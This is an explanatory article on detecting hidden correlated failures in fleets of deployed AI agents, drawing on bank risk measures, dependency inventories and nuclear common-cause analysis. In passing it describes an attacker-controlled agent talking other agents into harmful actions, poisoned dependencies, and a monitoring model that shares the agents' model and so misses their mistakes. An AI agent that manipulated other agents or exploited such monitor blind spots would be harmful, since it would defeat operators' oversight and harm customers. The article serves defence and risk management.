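# Detecting hidden correlated failures in fleets of deployed AI agents

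## What it means for a fleet of AI agents to fail together

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools. It takes in information, plans, and acts over many steps, and a person reviews those steps late or not at all. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) lists the typical actions as calling other programs, moving funds, sending messages, editing records and running code. If a chatbot drafts a mistaken refund letter, someone has time to catch the error, but not if an agent pays the refund itself.

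A fleet is a group of agents in use at the same time. One operator may run the whole fleet, or the agents may belong to many firms that share only the model they rent. Failures are correlated when they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Correlated failures usually have a shared cause, which is anything several agents depend on, such as a model version or a data feed, whose fault can make them all fail. Such a fault can be present for months without affecting any results, so the operator's records for those months will show no problem.

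Robotaxis are the most visible fleets of AI agents. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, as DiMauro reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Fleets of software agents draw less notice, but firms now use them for functions including customer operations, payments and code deployment, according to Nagaraj and Lee. A customer-service fleet may change bookings and issue refunds without a person reviewing its actions. In a coding fleet, a person often checks each change before it goes live, which works as long as errors arrive no faster than people can read them.

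In a smaller example from finance, what the agents share is easy to miss. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a design for institutional investing in which 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method, another acts as chief investment officer, and the agents review one another's work. According to the paper, if all the agents run on the same language model, their errors may be correlated in ways that this review doesn't fully detect, and the 21 methods can turn into "a single hidden bet". The portfolio formulas are deterministic code and do differ, but the agents share a weakness in the layer where language models judge the results.

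### Three ways to fail together

A common shock is a single event that acts on many agents at once. In December 2025 a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped in place with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections, and that the company paused its service. The cars all ran the same driving software and met the same unfamiliar condition, so they could fail together without communicating.

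More cars would not have helped. Nagaraj and Lee show that independent mistakes average out as a fleet grows, whereas a common shock keeps its full weight at any size, because each agent added to the fleet is one more that goes down on the same day. (Their paper is mathematical theory with illustrative numbers. It establishes how such risks behave under stated assumptions and does not measure any real fleet.)

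Contagion is failure that spreads from one agent to another. Suppose an airline's research agent misreads a fare rule and writes its mistake into a shared notes file. The agent that answers customers reads the file and promises refunds, and a third agent pays them. Only the first agent made an error of its own. Contagion leaves an order of events that a common shock lacks, so an operator with a good log can tell the two apart. Operators can easily overlook that an agent under an attacker's control can ask another agent for something in plain language, with a plausible reason. Nagaraj and Lee point out that separating the agents' passwords and tools does not prevent this. Whether the failure dies out or spreads through the fleet depends on how many other agents each failed agent causes to fail.

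In the remaining mechanism, agents react to one another and their reactions add up to a failure, even without an outside event or a faulty agent. In the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024), a San Francisco resident describes two weeks of empty Waymo cars beeping at each other in the parking lot next door, often in the middle of the night. According to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, Waymo attributed the noise to a collision-avoidance feature that makes a car honk when another comes too close. The feature is sensible on a road, but in a full parking lot it makes the cars honk at each other and keeps the neighbours awake.

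Noise is a mild outcome, but the same mechanism could matter a good deal in a market. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents can fail together even if each runs on a different model, provided they defer to each other more in bad times than in good. Using different models, the usual remedy for a shared weakness, does not prevent this. Nagaraj and Lee call it a conjecture that agents defer more in bad times, and the evidence they cite is mixed. Hansen and Lee (2025) gave language models a herding experiment previously run on financial professionals. The models herded less than the humans, following their own private information 61–97% of the time, against 46–51%. When instructed to maximise profit, however, the models began to follow the crowd where that was profitable. Nobody has yet tested whether agents defer to each other more under stress.

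The mechanisms can be hard to tell apart from the outside. When at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan in spring 2026, the police could give only "system failure" as the cause (Reuters, 2026).

It is unclear how often agents that share a model fail together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published that February, treats it as a plausible risk but finds little evidence so far from deployed systems. By August, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) stated that the possibility "is no longer a conjecture". It cites a study of a three-agent triage system in which the joint error rate was 3.53 times what independent errors would produce, and 57.2% of the errors occurred when the agents agreed. Those agents used older kinds of machine learning (one was a random forest, which combines many decision trees) on network-intrusion and hospital-readmission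 data, and the study did not vary whether they shared a model. The result is good evidence that correlated failure can be large in a small system, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating how large it would be among a thousand language-model agents.

### Two fleets with almost the same average

Two imaginary fleets each have 1,000 agents. In fleet A, each agent fails on 1% of days, independently of the rest. In fleet B, each agent fails independently on 0.9% of days, and there is also a 0.1% chance each day that all 1,000 fail at once.

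The marginal failure rate is how often a single agent fails, regardless of what the others do. For fleet A it is 1%. For fleet B it is the chance of a shock plus the chance of an ordinary failure on a day without one, which is 0.1% + 99.9% × 0.9% = 0.9991%. Over 1,000 days, fleet A should produce about 10,000 agent failures and fleet B about 9,991, but about 1,000 of fleet B's failures should fall on a single day.

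| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal failure rate | 1% | 0.9991% |
| Average failures on a day without a shock | 10 | 9 |
| Days on which two given agents both fail | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| Days on which all 1,000 fail | practically none | 0.1% |
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.10 |

Fleet B's chance of avoiding a shock is 0.999^90, or about 91%, over 90 days and 69% over a full year. During such a stretch, fleet B shows steady performance, meaning its daily failure count stays in a narrow band around its average. The count is between 3 and 15 on more than 95% of days. Fleet A's count is between 4 and 16 about as often.

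After 90 days without a shock, an operator comparing the two dashboards might notice about 900 failures in fleet A and 810 in fleet B, and would conclude that fleet B is better. Studying fleet B's record more closely would not reveal the coming shock, because the record up to that day is exactly what 1,000 independent agents with a 0.9% failure rate would produce. Even value-at-risk, the loss that is not exceeded with a stated probability such as 99%, does not reflect an event this rare.

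The fleets differ in their joint failure rate, J, which is the share of days on which every agent in a group fails. For a given pair of agents, J is one day in 10,000 in fleet A and about one in 925 in fleet B. For the whole fleet, J is too small to plan for in fleet A and is one day in 1,000 in fleet B. A support team big enough to stand in for 30 failed agents would almost never run short with fleet A, but with fleet B it would eventually face a day when every agent failed and it could cover only 3% of the work.

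Error correlation, written ρ, puts the tendency of two agents to fail together on a standard scale. Mark each agent 1 on a day it fails and 0 on a day it succeeds, and take the correlation between the two columns of marks. With p for the marginal failure rate and J for the pair's joint failure rate,

ρ = (J − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Independent agents have J = p², so ρ is 0 in fleet A. In fleet B it is only about 0.10, even though the entire fleet can fail at once. The correlation also doesn't determine how bad the worst day is. A hypothetical fleet C has bad days 9% of the time. On those days each agent fails independently with probability 11%, and on other days none fail. Its marginal failure rate is 0.99% and its error correlation is also about 0.10, but only around 110 agents fail on a typical bad day. An operator therefore needs the joint failure rate of the whole group as well as the correlation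 between pairs.

Real fleets have the same blind spot, even though a shock may take out only a third of the agents and its probability changes whenever someone updates the software.

### How researchers score reliability now

Evaluators usually give an agent a set of tasks and report the share it completes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) argue that this number leaves out too much. They define twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is how well it keeps working when tools break, data formats change or a user rephrases the request. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

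They tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did each task five times. They also reworded instructions, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. Across models released over the 24 months up to May 2026, accuracy climbed but overall reliability improved only a little. Calibration, the match between confidence and success, improved noticeably. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

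This improves on a single accuracy figure, and the metrics make sense for one agent, but in a fleet a better score can mean a greater risk that all the agents fail together. To score outcome consistency, Rabanser and colleagues take the share p̂ of successful runs on a task, compute (2p̂ − 1)², and average over tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, as do five failures, while three successes in five score 0.04. They reasonably prefer an agent that always fails on the same 40% of tasks to one that fails 40% of the time on every task, since a developer can identify the tasks the first agent fails on and avoid using it for them. But if 1,000 copies of the consistent agent are given the same task, they will all succeed or all fail. With 1,000 copies of the erratic agent, about 400 will fail on any given task, and practically never all 1,000, if their errors are otherwise independent.

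Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But each score still measures a single agent. On an ordinary day, an agent from fleet B will score slightly higher than one from fleet A. Fault injection comes closest to testing for fleet-wide failure, and most models handled the faults well, but those faults occurred in one agent's test run, whereas in a fleet a tool can fail for every agent at once. The team leaves reliability across many agents to future work and notes that classical results on combining several agents' answers assume independent errors, while language-model agents often share training data and ways of failing.

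Live monitoring has a similar limit. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends automated systems that monitor an agent's actions in real time, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call in a human. These systems should catch many of the ten or so failures on a normal day. But on the day of a shock, 1,000 alarms reach the same few people at once, and some payments will already have gone out.

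### The order of the work

An operator who wants to find fleet B's weakness before the agents fail together must first choose suitable metrics, since an average that barely registers a one-in-1,000 event will hide the weakness at every later stage. The operator can then list what the agents share, even before anything has gone wrong. The operator can use the list to choose which agents to compare, then give them the same tasks and measure how often they fail on the same ones. Any list will miss some shared causes, so the operator also has to infer them from patterns in live records. Because those records don't cover conditions that have never occurred, the operator also needs stress tests, which impose an adverse condition on the fleet or on a simulation of it. The last step is supervision across firms, because a fault in one popular model can reach hundreds of companies on the same morning,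 and each company can see only its own agents.

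## Why averages and value-at-risk miss rare shared failures

Fleets A and B have almost the same average because an average weights each day by its probability, and fleet B's worst day is rare.

Averages also mislead when an operator multiplies them together. Suppose an agent takes one harmful action on 99 days out of 100, causing a loss of 1, and ten harmful actions on the remaining day, each causing a loss of 10. Averaged over days, the number of actions is 1.09 and the loss per action is 1.09, which suggests a daily loss of about 1.2. The true average is 1.99, because the bad day has both more actions and a greater loss per action. An attack on an agent can follow this pattern because it causes more harmful actions, makes them harder to detect and gives each one access to more accounts. Nagaraj and Lee simulate such a case with illustrative numbers, in which attacks trigger 3% of sessions.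 The true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the averages, and attacks account for 98% of the worst 1% of sessions.

Banks have dealt with rare, large losses for much longer than operators of AI agents have, and most of the vocabulary for measuring such losses comes from bank regulation.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Let L be the loss on a given day and τ a probability close to 1, such as 99%. Value-at-risk (VaR) is

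VaR_τ(L) = the smallest ℓ for which P(L ≤ ℓ) ≥ τ.

Expected shortfall (ES) is the average of VaR over all the levels from τ up to 1:

ES_τ(L) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from τ to 1.

At τ = 99%, losses exceed VaR on at most 1% of days, and ES is the average loss over the worst 1% of days. If several days tie at the cutoff, the average includes only enough of them to fill the 1%.

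Holton's *History of Value-at-Risk* (2002) suggests that the first published value-at-risk (VaR) measure may be a 1945 example by Leavens, a portfolio of ten bonds that default independently. Leavens seems to have measured risk by the standard deviation, which would have been about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten) if the bonds had always defaulted together. In 1980 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to require securities firms to set aside enough money, called capital, to cover a month's losses with 95% confidence. Firms adopted VaR internally because each trading desk had its own risk measures, so nobody could add the crude-oil desk's figure to the yen desk's. J.P. Morgan published its method in October 1994, with free data on about twenty markets, and it became the benchmark, according to MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001). From 1998 banks could use their own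 VaR models to calculate the capital that regulators required.

The market stress of 2007–08 exposed weaknesses in those rules, according to the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016). The committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed replacing VaR with ES in 2012 and chose the confidence level for ES in its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013). Its main complaint was that VaR does not capture tail risk, the risk of losses beyond the threshold. It also found that the old rules had "incentivised banks to take on tail risk". For example, a trade that earns a little on most days but loses a large sum on one day in 200 adds to a bank's profits and may add nothing to its 99% VaR.

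The committee replaced 99% VaR with 97.5% ES because it expected ES to capture a broadly similar amount of risk and to give generally more stable results. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The change therefore matters most when losses are far from normal, such as when a shock stops a whole fleet.

### Sharing a model can lower value-at-risk

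Value-at-risk (VaR) does not depend on the size of the losses beyond its threshold. If a service loses nothing on 99.5% of days, its 99% VaR is 0 whether it loses 100 or 10,000 on the other 0.5%.

VaR can also rise when an operator pools independent risks. Suppose a company runs two services, and each has a 0.7% chance per day of losing 100. Each service alone has a 99% VaR of 0, since it loses nothing on 99.3% of days. If they fail independently, the probability that neither has a loss on a given day is 0.993², or 98.6%. That is below 99%, so the 99% VaR of the combined loss is 100.

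Suppose the company moves both services onto one model, and the services always fail on the same days. The combined loss is 200 on 0.7% of days and 0 on the rest, so the 99% VaR falls back to 0.

| | Mean loss | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service | 0.7 | 0 | 70 |
| Two services, independent | 1.4 | 100 | 100.5 |
| Two services, always failing together | 1.4 | 0 | 140 |

The company has replaced two separate weaknesses with a shared one, but its average loss has not changed and its VaR has improved. A measure useful for detecting correlated failures should rise here, as ES does, from 100.5 to 140.

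Adding up VaR reports from separate teams can hide losses in the same way. If 100 teams each run one such service and the services fail independently, every team can correctly report a 99% VaR of 0. The reports then add up to 0, even though the company will lose at least 100 on half of all days.

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) set out four properties that a risk measure should have in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, and called a measure with all four coherent. A portfolio that never loses more than another should not have a higher risk. Adding a guaranteed loss of 10 should raise the risk by 10, and doubling every loss should double the risk. The risk of two portfolios together should be no more than the sum of their separate risks, which is called subadditivity. ES has all four properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity. Heath, a co-author of the paper, concluded in a talk of the same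 title that using VaR "can discourage diversification".

Artzner and colleagues defend subadditivity by remarking that "a merger does not create extra risk" (quoted in Rau-Bredow). The remark is easy to misapply to AI agents because it is about adding up losses whose probabilities stay the same, whereas moving two services onto one model changes how likely they are to fail together. The move raises their combined ES from 100.5 to 140, which is the sum of their separate figures and the maximum under subadditivity.

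An operator often won't know which of the two figures applies. The Basel Committee had a similar problem because its correlation estimates were very unstable, particularly under stress, and the benefits of diversification could disappear. It proposed averaging the ES of the whole bank with the sum of the ES figures for each main type of risk. For the two services, this gives about 120. The equal weights are a convention, but they prevent an operator from assuming full independence without evidence.

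### The common-shock theorem

Nagaraj and Lee derive a formula for the risk that a common shock leaves in a very large fleet. Their monograph begins with the risk that one agent poses to one firm, then moves to fleets, where it introduces the common-shock theorem. Later chapters add changes over time, live controls, deliberate attackers and an arms race between attack and defence. The monograph is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve, where both work.

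Let K be the number of agents. On a given day a shock occurs with probability p, and B is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The harm from agent k is

L_k = a_k M B + ξ_k,

where M is the size of the shock, a_k is the agent's exposure to it, and ξ_k is the agent's individual harm, which has mean μ and finite variance. Individual harms are independent of one another and of the shock. The exposures average 1 across a large fleet.

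The average harm per agent is then M B times the average exposure, plus the average of the individual harms. As K grows, the average of the individual harms converges to μ by the law of large numbers, but the shock term does not shrink, because B has the same value for every agent. In the limit, average harm is M + μ on a day with a shock and μ on any other day.

ES converges along with average harm. If two losses differ by d on average (ignoring sign), their ES figures differ by at most d/(1 − τ), and here d goes to zero. So it is enough to find the ES of M B + μ. The properties of a coherent measure allow μ and M to come outside, which gives M × ES_τ(B) + μ. If p is no greater than 1 − τ, all the shock days fit inside the worst 1 − τ share of days. The average of B over that share is p/(1 − τ), and therefore

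ES_τ → M p/(1 − τ) + μ.

The mean is M p + μ, which is lower than expected shortfall (ES) by M p τ/(1 − τ). This gap does not depend on the number of agents. Without a shock, both ES and the mean equal μ.

With M = 100, p = 0.5%, τ = 99% and μ = 1, the mean is 1.5, the 99% VaR is 1 and the 99% ES is 51. In 1,000 days, we expect five with a harm of 101 and 995 with a harm of 1. The ES is the average over the worst ten days, which are the five shock days and five ordinary ones. These figures are per agent, so the total ES is 51,000 for a fleet of 1,000 agents and 510,000 for a fleet of 10,000.

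If there were no shock and individual harms had a standard deviation of 1, the ES per agent would be about 1.3 for 100 agents and 1.03 for 10,000. A larger fleet therefore removes the risk from variation in individual harms. Nagaraj and Lee find the same pattern in a simulation with other values, where ES settles at 0.752, close to the predicted 0.750.

ES also depends on the choice of τ. At the Basel level of 97.5%, ES in the example is 21, because the tail contains the five shock days and twenty ordinary ones. At 99.5% it is 101, because the tail contains only the five shock days. If a shock reaches only a third of the fleet, ES at 99% falls from 51 to about 18.

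Nagaraj and Lee relate the theorem to the credit-risk models of Vasicek and Gordy, in which each borrower defaults when a mixture of a common factor, such as the economy, and a private one crosses a threshold. Given the state of the common factor, private bad luck averages out across a large loan book, but a recession affects the whole book. Their AI shock is simpler because it is either on or off, whereas an economy can be bad to any degree. The credit models are part of the basis for bank capital rules, which require banks to cover losses up to the 99.9% level.

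A bank can hold capital against its ES, but Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent. A financial reserve can offset lost money but can't undo a database leak, and there is no agreed rate for converting leaked records into wrong refunds. ES is still useful for comparing fleets or designs, provided the operator calculates it separately for each kind of harm.

### A record without a shock

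The figure of 51 depends on knowing p and M. An operator who calculates ES from the fleet's records alone may get a very different answer. At p = 0.5% a day, a 250-day record has a 29% chance (0.995^250) of containing no shock. If it contains none, the worst 1% of days are ordinary, and the calculated ES is about 1, the same as the VaR.

A record that does contain a shock is not much more reliable. The worst 1% of 250 days is two and a half days, so each shock day changes the result a lot.

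| Shock days in 250 | Chance | 99% ES calculated from the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 1 |
| 1 | 36% | 41 |
| 2 | 22% | 81 |
| 3 or more | 13% | 101 |

The true value is 51, but no record of this length gives that figure. Two operators with identical fleets could both calculate correctly after the same year, yet one could report 1 and the other 81.

Currency traders had the same problem in the 1990s. GlobalCapital's *VAR* describes the Thai baht, whose volatility was only 2–3% before Thailand devalued it. A VaR calculated from that record did not reflect the risk of devaluation, although traders could have considered Mexico's earlier devaluation when setting their limits.

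The Basel Committee concluded that banks entered the 2007–08 crisis with too little capital partly because they had calibrated their measures to current, calm conditions. Its proposal requires banks to calculate expected shortfall (ES) for the most severe 12 months in a history going back at least to 2005. Few banks have data that old for everything they trade, so the proposal lets them use a smaller set of risk factors with long histories and scale up the result. They multiply it by the ratio of today's ES with all the factors to today's ES with the smaller set.

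An operator could try something similar with the older parts of a fleet's infrastructure. A payment service may have ten years of outage records even if the agents that use it are eight months old. But this works only for shocks that come through the payment service. The old records would not include a fault in the language model, and the scaling ratio would not reflect it either if the past eight months were calm.

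### What a clean record can rule out

A record without failures does put a limit on how likely a shock can be. If the chance of a shock is p per day and days are independent, n days pass without one with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an event's probability per period is about 3/n after n periods without the event. If the probability were higher, n periods without the event would occur less than 5% of the time.

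After 250 clean days, the bound on p is 1.2% a day. In the example fleet, once p reaches 1%, shocks make up all of the worst 1% of days and ES is 101. A clean year is therefore compatible with any ES from 1 to 101. Lowering the bound to 0.1% a day would take 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years.

For a shock that hits every agent at once, n is the number of days the fleet has run. If 1,000 agents run for 250 days, such a shock has had only 250 chances to occur, so the bound is 3 divided by 250, or 1.2% per day. Using the 250,000 agent-days as n is an easy mistake, and it gives a bound 1,000 times lower, 0.0012%. That lower bound would be reasonable for the failure of a single agent, if agents failed independently.

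The rule also assumes that p has stayed the same. When a provider replaces the underlying model, the old record is weak evidence about faults in the new one, and an operator should restart the count for that cause. If the model is replaced every 30 days, the bound never gets below about 10% a day. The count for an unchanged payment service can continue, which is a good reason to keep a separate count for each shared cause.

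Nagaraj and Lee consider the lack of data the main obstacle to applying their theory, since an operator may have seen "zero or one fleet-wide events in an entire history". They recommend assuming a range of values for p and M, instead of using a single estimate, and checking how much the answer changes.

### Measuring the fleet in a bad state

An operator can ask how the fleet performs once it is in a bad state, instead of how likely that state is. Researchers who study financial crises took this approach because they could not predict which bank would fail. Nagaraj and Lee adopt it for agents and describe two of its measures.

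CoVaR is the value-at-risk of the whole system given that one institution is in distress. For a fleet, the institution could be a model provider or a group of agents. Suppose a fleet has at most 15 failures on 90% of normal days, but at most 240 on 90% of days when its search tool is slow. Failures are then strongly associated with the slow tool, however rarely it is slow. The comparison doesn't prove that the slow tool caused the failures, since an outage at the cloud provider could have caused both.

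SRISK is a financial firm's expected shortfall of capital if the market crashes. Agents have no capital, so the nearest equivalent is probably backup capacity, meaning the people or simpler systems that can take over their work. If an outage of a shared tool would stop 600 agents on average and the backup team can do the work of 30, the expected shortfall is the work of 570.

To calculate either measure, an operator needs the time of every failure on a common clock and a log of which model version and tools each agent was using. The operator also needs to define distress using something other than the fleet's own failures, such as the tool's response time. Otherwise, days in distress will have many failures by definition.

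Even good logs may contain too few days when a tool is in distress. If that happens on 1% of days, it takes about 10,000 days, or 27 years, to collect 100 of them, and only one of those should exceed the 99% CoVaR. An operator could use a less extreme level, such as the median or the 90% level in the example, or deliberately cause the distress in a test.

### Value-at-risk as a limit for ordinary days

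*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, defends VaR. It examines violations of subadditivity in theory and by simulation, and concludes that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, so coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure.

Value-at-risk (VaR) works well for a fleet's ordinary failures. If two separate fleets each have 1,000 agents, and each agent fails independently on 0.9% of days, the 99% VaR is 17 failures a day for each fleet. For the two fleets together it is below 30, which is less than the sum of 34. VaR works well here because the total of many small, independent failures is close to normally distributed.

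The two services that each lose 100 on 0.7% of days are an exception because their losses are rare, large and all-or-nothing. A fleet-wide shock is a loss of this kind. Embrechts and colleagues give another exception, in which very large losses are common enough to make the mean infinite. The VaR of two such losses together exceeds the sum of their separate VaRs, but ES can't be used instead because it is also infinite.

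VaR's main advantage is that an operator can check it. Failures should exceed a correct 99% limit on two or three days out of 250, and if days are independent, the chance of seven or more such days is less than 2%. An operator who sees that many has good reason to look for a condition that moderately affects many agents. ES is harder to check because it depends on both how often the worst losses occur and how large they are.

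The operator of fleet B could therefore use a limit of 17 failures for staffing and daily alarms, but that limit would be a poor guide to the fleet's total risk because the 99% expected shortfall is about 116 failures.

Raising the VaR level only moves the threshold. In the common-shock example, the 99.9% VaR is 101, which includes the shock, but a shock with a daily probability of 0.05% would still fall outside it. Small differences in p also have large effects near the threshold. As p rises from 0.9% to 1.1%, the 99% VaR jumps from 1 to 101, while ES goes from 91 to 101. An operator under pressure to meet a VaR limit could do so by making a disaster slightly less likely, or just by lowering the estimate of its probability.

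### Which metrics to report together

A useful report would give the average harm, the VaR with the number of days that exceeded it, and the ES for several assumed shock probabilities. It would also state how many periods have passed without a shock since the last relevant change, and the upper bound that follows from the rule of three. For the fleet in the example, after 250 clean days, the central part of the report would look like this:

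| Assumed chance of a shock per day | Mean harm | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 1 | 51 |
| 1.2% | 2.2 | 101 | 101 |

The record is compatible with every row, so an operator who reports only one should have to justify excluding the rest, for example with a test or a longer record of the same component.

The table also assumes a shock of 100 per agent. An operator can often work out an upper limit for this figure in advance from what the agents have permission to do. An agent that can make 40 refunds an hour, each of up to £50, and would be stopped within two hours can pay out at most £4,000 in error. For 1,000 agents the maximum is £4 million, provided they would still be stopped within two hours if they all went wrong at once. Whether a single fault could affect all 1,000 depends on what they share.

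## Listing what the agents share and reading past incidents

In November 2026 the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report on how AI failures could spread between companies. Its main finding is that seemingly independent AI systems can share underlying weaknesses (University of St. Gallen, *AI Resilience*, 2026). *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the two ways losses can spread, according to the report. The first is concentration, where many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption reaches them all. The second is correlation, where systems with no provider in common still fail in similar ways because they have similar data, architecture or decision logic.

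The researchers interviewed 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists but did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. The report sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how far the losses could spread, but the zones are conceptual and have no failure probabilities, according to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026). The report is therefore informed opinion, much of it from a company that insures businesses. Its advice is more useful than its evidence, and an operator can find most concentration by listing what its agents share.

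### One row per group of agents

The list needs one row for each group of agents with the same configuration. The columns cover the base model and its version, the fine-tuning data (extra examples that adapted the model to the job), the prompts (standing instructions), the tools and their credentials, the retrieval sources (documents the agents consult), the cloud region, the model that monitors the agents, and the people who review their work.

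Suppose an airline has 1,000 agents in three groups, each on a different company's model.

| Group | Base model | Fine-tuning data | Prompts | Tools | Credentials | Retrieval sources | Cloud region | Monitoring model | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat (600) | Model A, 3.1 | 2025 chats | House style 12 | Booking system | Key 1 | Fare rules | Unknown | Model B | Service desk |
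| Rebooking (300) | Model B, "latest" | None | House style 12 | Booking system | Key 1 | Fare rules | Cloud X, east | Model B | Service desk |
| Refunds (100) | Model C, 7.0 | 2025 chats | Refund rules 4 | Booking system, payments | Key 2 | Fare rules | Cloud Y, north | Model B | Service desk |

The airline's agents run on a diverse set of base models, but they share other dependencies that could make them fail together. All 1,000 agents look up prices in the same fare rules, so one wrong line there could cause errors in every group on the same morning. If Key 1 expires, 900 agents lose access to the booking system. The same service desk reviews the work of all three groups and may not keep up if they all need help at once.

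The entry "latest" means the supplier can replace the model overnight without the airline doing anything. The airline then can't tell when to restart its count of clean days, so it should either stay on one version or log which version answers each request.

Model B also monitors agents that run on Model B, so the monitor may miss the same mistakes that the agents miss. A protective tool can also cause a failure itself. Cueto reports that the Zurich study cites the 2024 IT outage, in which a faulty update to cybersecurity software disabled about 8.5 million devices. AI had no direct part in that outage, but a faulty monitoring model installed across a whole fleet could similarly affect every agent in it.

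Logs are a better source for the table than design documents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends that organisations be able to trace which model, prompt, retrieval source and tool call produced an action. An operator with such logs can compare the intended configuration with what the agents actually use. The two often differ, for example because someone gave a group a spare key during an outage and forgot to revoke it. If a cell stays "unknown", it is safer to assume that the group shares that item with the others.

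### Tracing suppliers' suppliers

The Zurich report advises companies to map their dependencies beyond direct suppliers. According to Netzwoche, this means recording which other service providers, models and data sources each AI supplier relies on.

The airline could start with the suppliers that appear in the most rows and ask each one, in writing, which models and data sources it uses, where they run, what it falls back on when they fail, and how much notice it gives before changing any of them. It can then ask the companies named in the answers the same questions. The question about fallbacks is easy to leave out. If the supplier of Model A switches to Cloud Y whenever Cloud X goes down, the chat agents and the refund agents stop being independent during the outage, because both then rely on Cloud Y.

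The airline can check some of the answers. Many software suppliers publish a list of subprocessors, the companies that handle personal data on their behalf, because European data protection law gives customers a say in who they are. The airline's own network logs record which outside addresses its tools contact. If status pages show that two supposedly unrelated suppliers went down in the same hour three times last year, the two probably have something in common. The airline can stop following a branch once it reaches something its agents could do without for a day.

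Even a diligent operator will not find everything its agents share. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, follow the chain from the developer that trains a model, through the companies that adapt it, to the firm that uses it, and conclude that no single actor has a complete picture. A contract can help when a supplier keeps a known risk confidential. But a supplier may also not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact and appear only once the system is in use. A questionnaire will not reveal these risks if nobody in the chain knows about them.

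### A concentration index

A single number can summarise each column of the inventory. Let sᵢ be the share of the fleet that depends on supplier i. The concentration index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … ,

and 1/H is the effective number of suppliers. Economists use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to measure how concentrated a market is.

The airline's three models have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, so H = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46, equivalent to 2.2 equal suppliers. Suppose the supplier of Model A then answers that the model runs in the same region of Cloud X as Model B. The shares at the cloud layer are 90% and 10%, so H = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, equivalent to 1.2 equal suppliers. Although the airline pays three companies for three models, it has little more protection against a cloud outage than it would with one supplier.

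The index is directly related to risk. Suppose each supplier fails on a share q of days, independently of the others, and stops every agent that depends on it. The share of the fleet that is down then averages q, however the airline divides its agents, and has variance q(1 − q)H. If q is 1%, the average is 1% whether or not the two models share a cloud, but sharing one raises the standard deviation from 6.7% to 9.0% of the fleet.

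When the operator discovers that two suppliers depend on the same thing, the index H rises by 2sᵢsⱼ, which here is 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36. An index calculated from an incomplete inventory is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

The airline should calculate H separately for each column and never average the results. H is already 1 for the booking system, the fare rules and the service desk. The shares should also reflect what the agents can do. Refund agents are 10% of the fleet but make all the payments, so H for the base model is also 1 if the airline weights agents by the money they can move.

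A faulty update or a poisoned dependency (a software component that an attacker has tampered with) is a common shock in Nagaraj and Lee's theory. They conclude that monitoring can't remove the risk of such a shock, and that reducing it means limiting dependence on any single foundation model beforehand. A maximum value of H is a simple way to set that limit, but an operator who meets it by adding a supplier should check that H has also fallen at the deeper layers. H also doesn't measure how likely a supplier is to fail, so a fleet with one excellent supplier may be safer than one with three poor ones.

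### How nuclear engineers code shared failures

Estimating how likely shared failures are requires a record of past ones. Nuclear engineers have kept such records for decades because a reactor's safety depends on backup pumps, valves and generators, and three backup pumps provide little protection if the same debris can clog them all.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's coding guide, *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), defines a common-cause event as one in which two or more components fail or degrade because of a single shared cause, close enough in time to threaten the function they serve. Analysts record the cause separately from the coupling factor, the feature that exposed several components to it. If moisture causes two pumps to fail, the coupling factor might be that both stand in the same room. For agents, the cause might be a wrong fare rule, and the coupling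 factor might be the file they share. The airline can correct the rule, but only stopping all three groups from reading the same file protects it against the next wrong rule.

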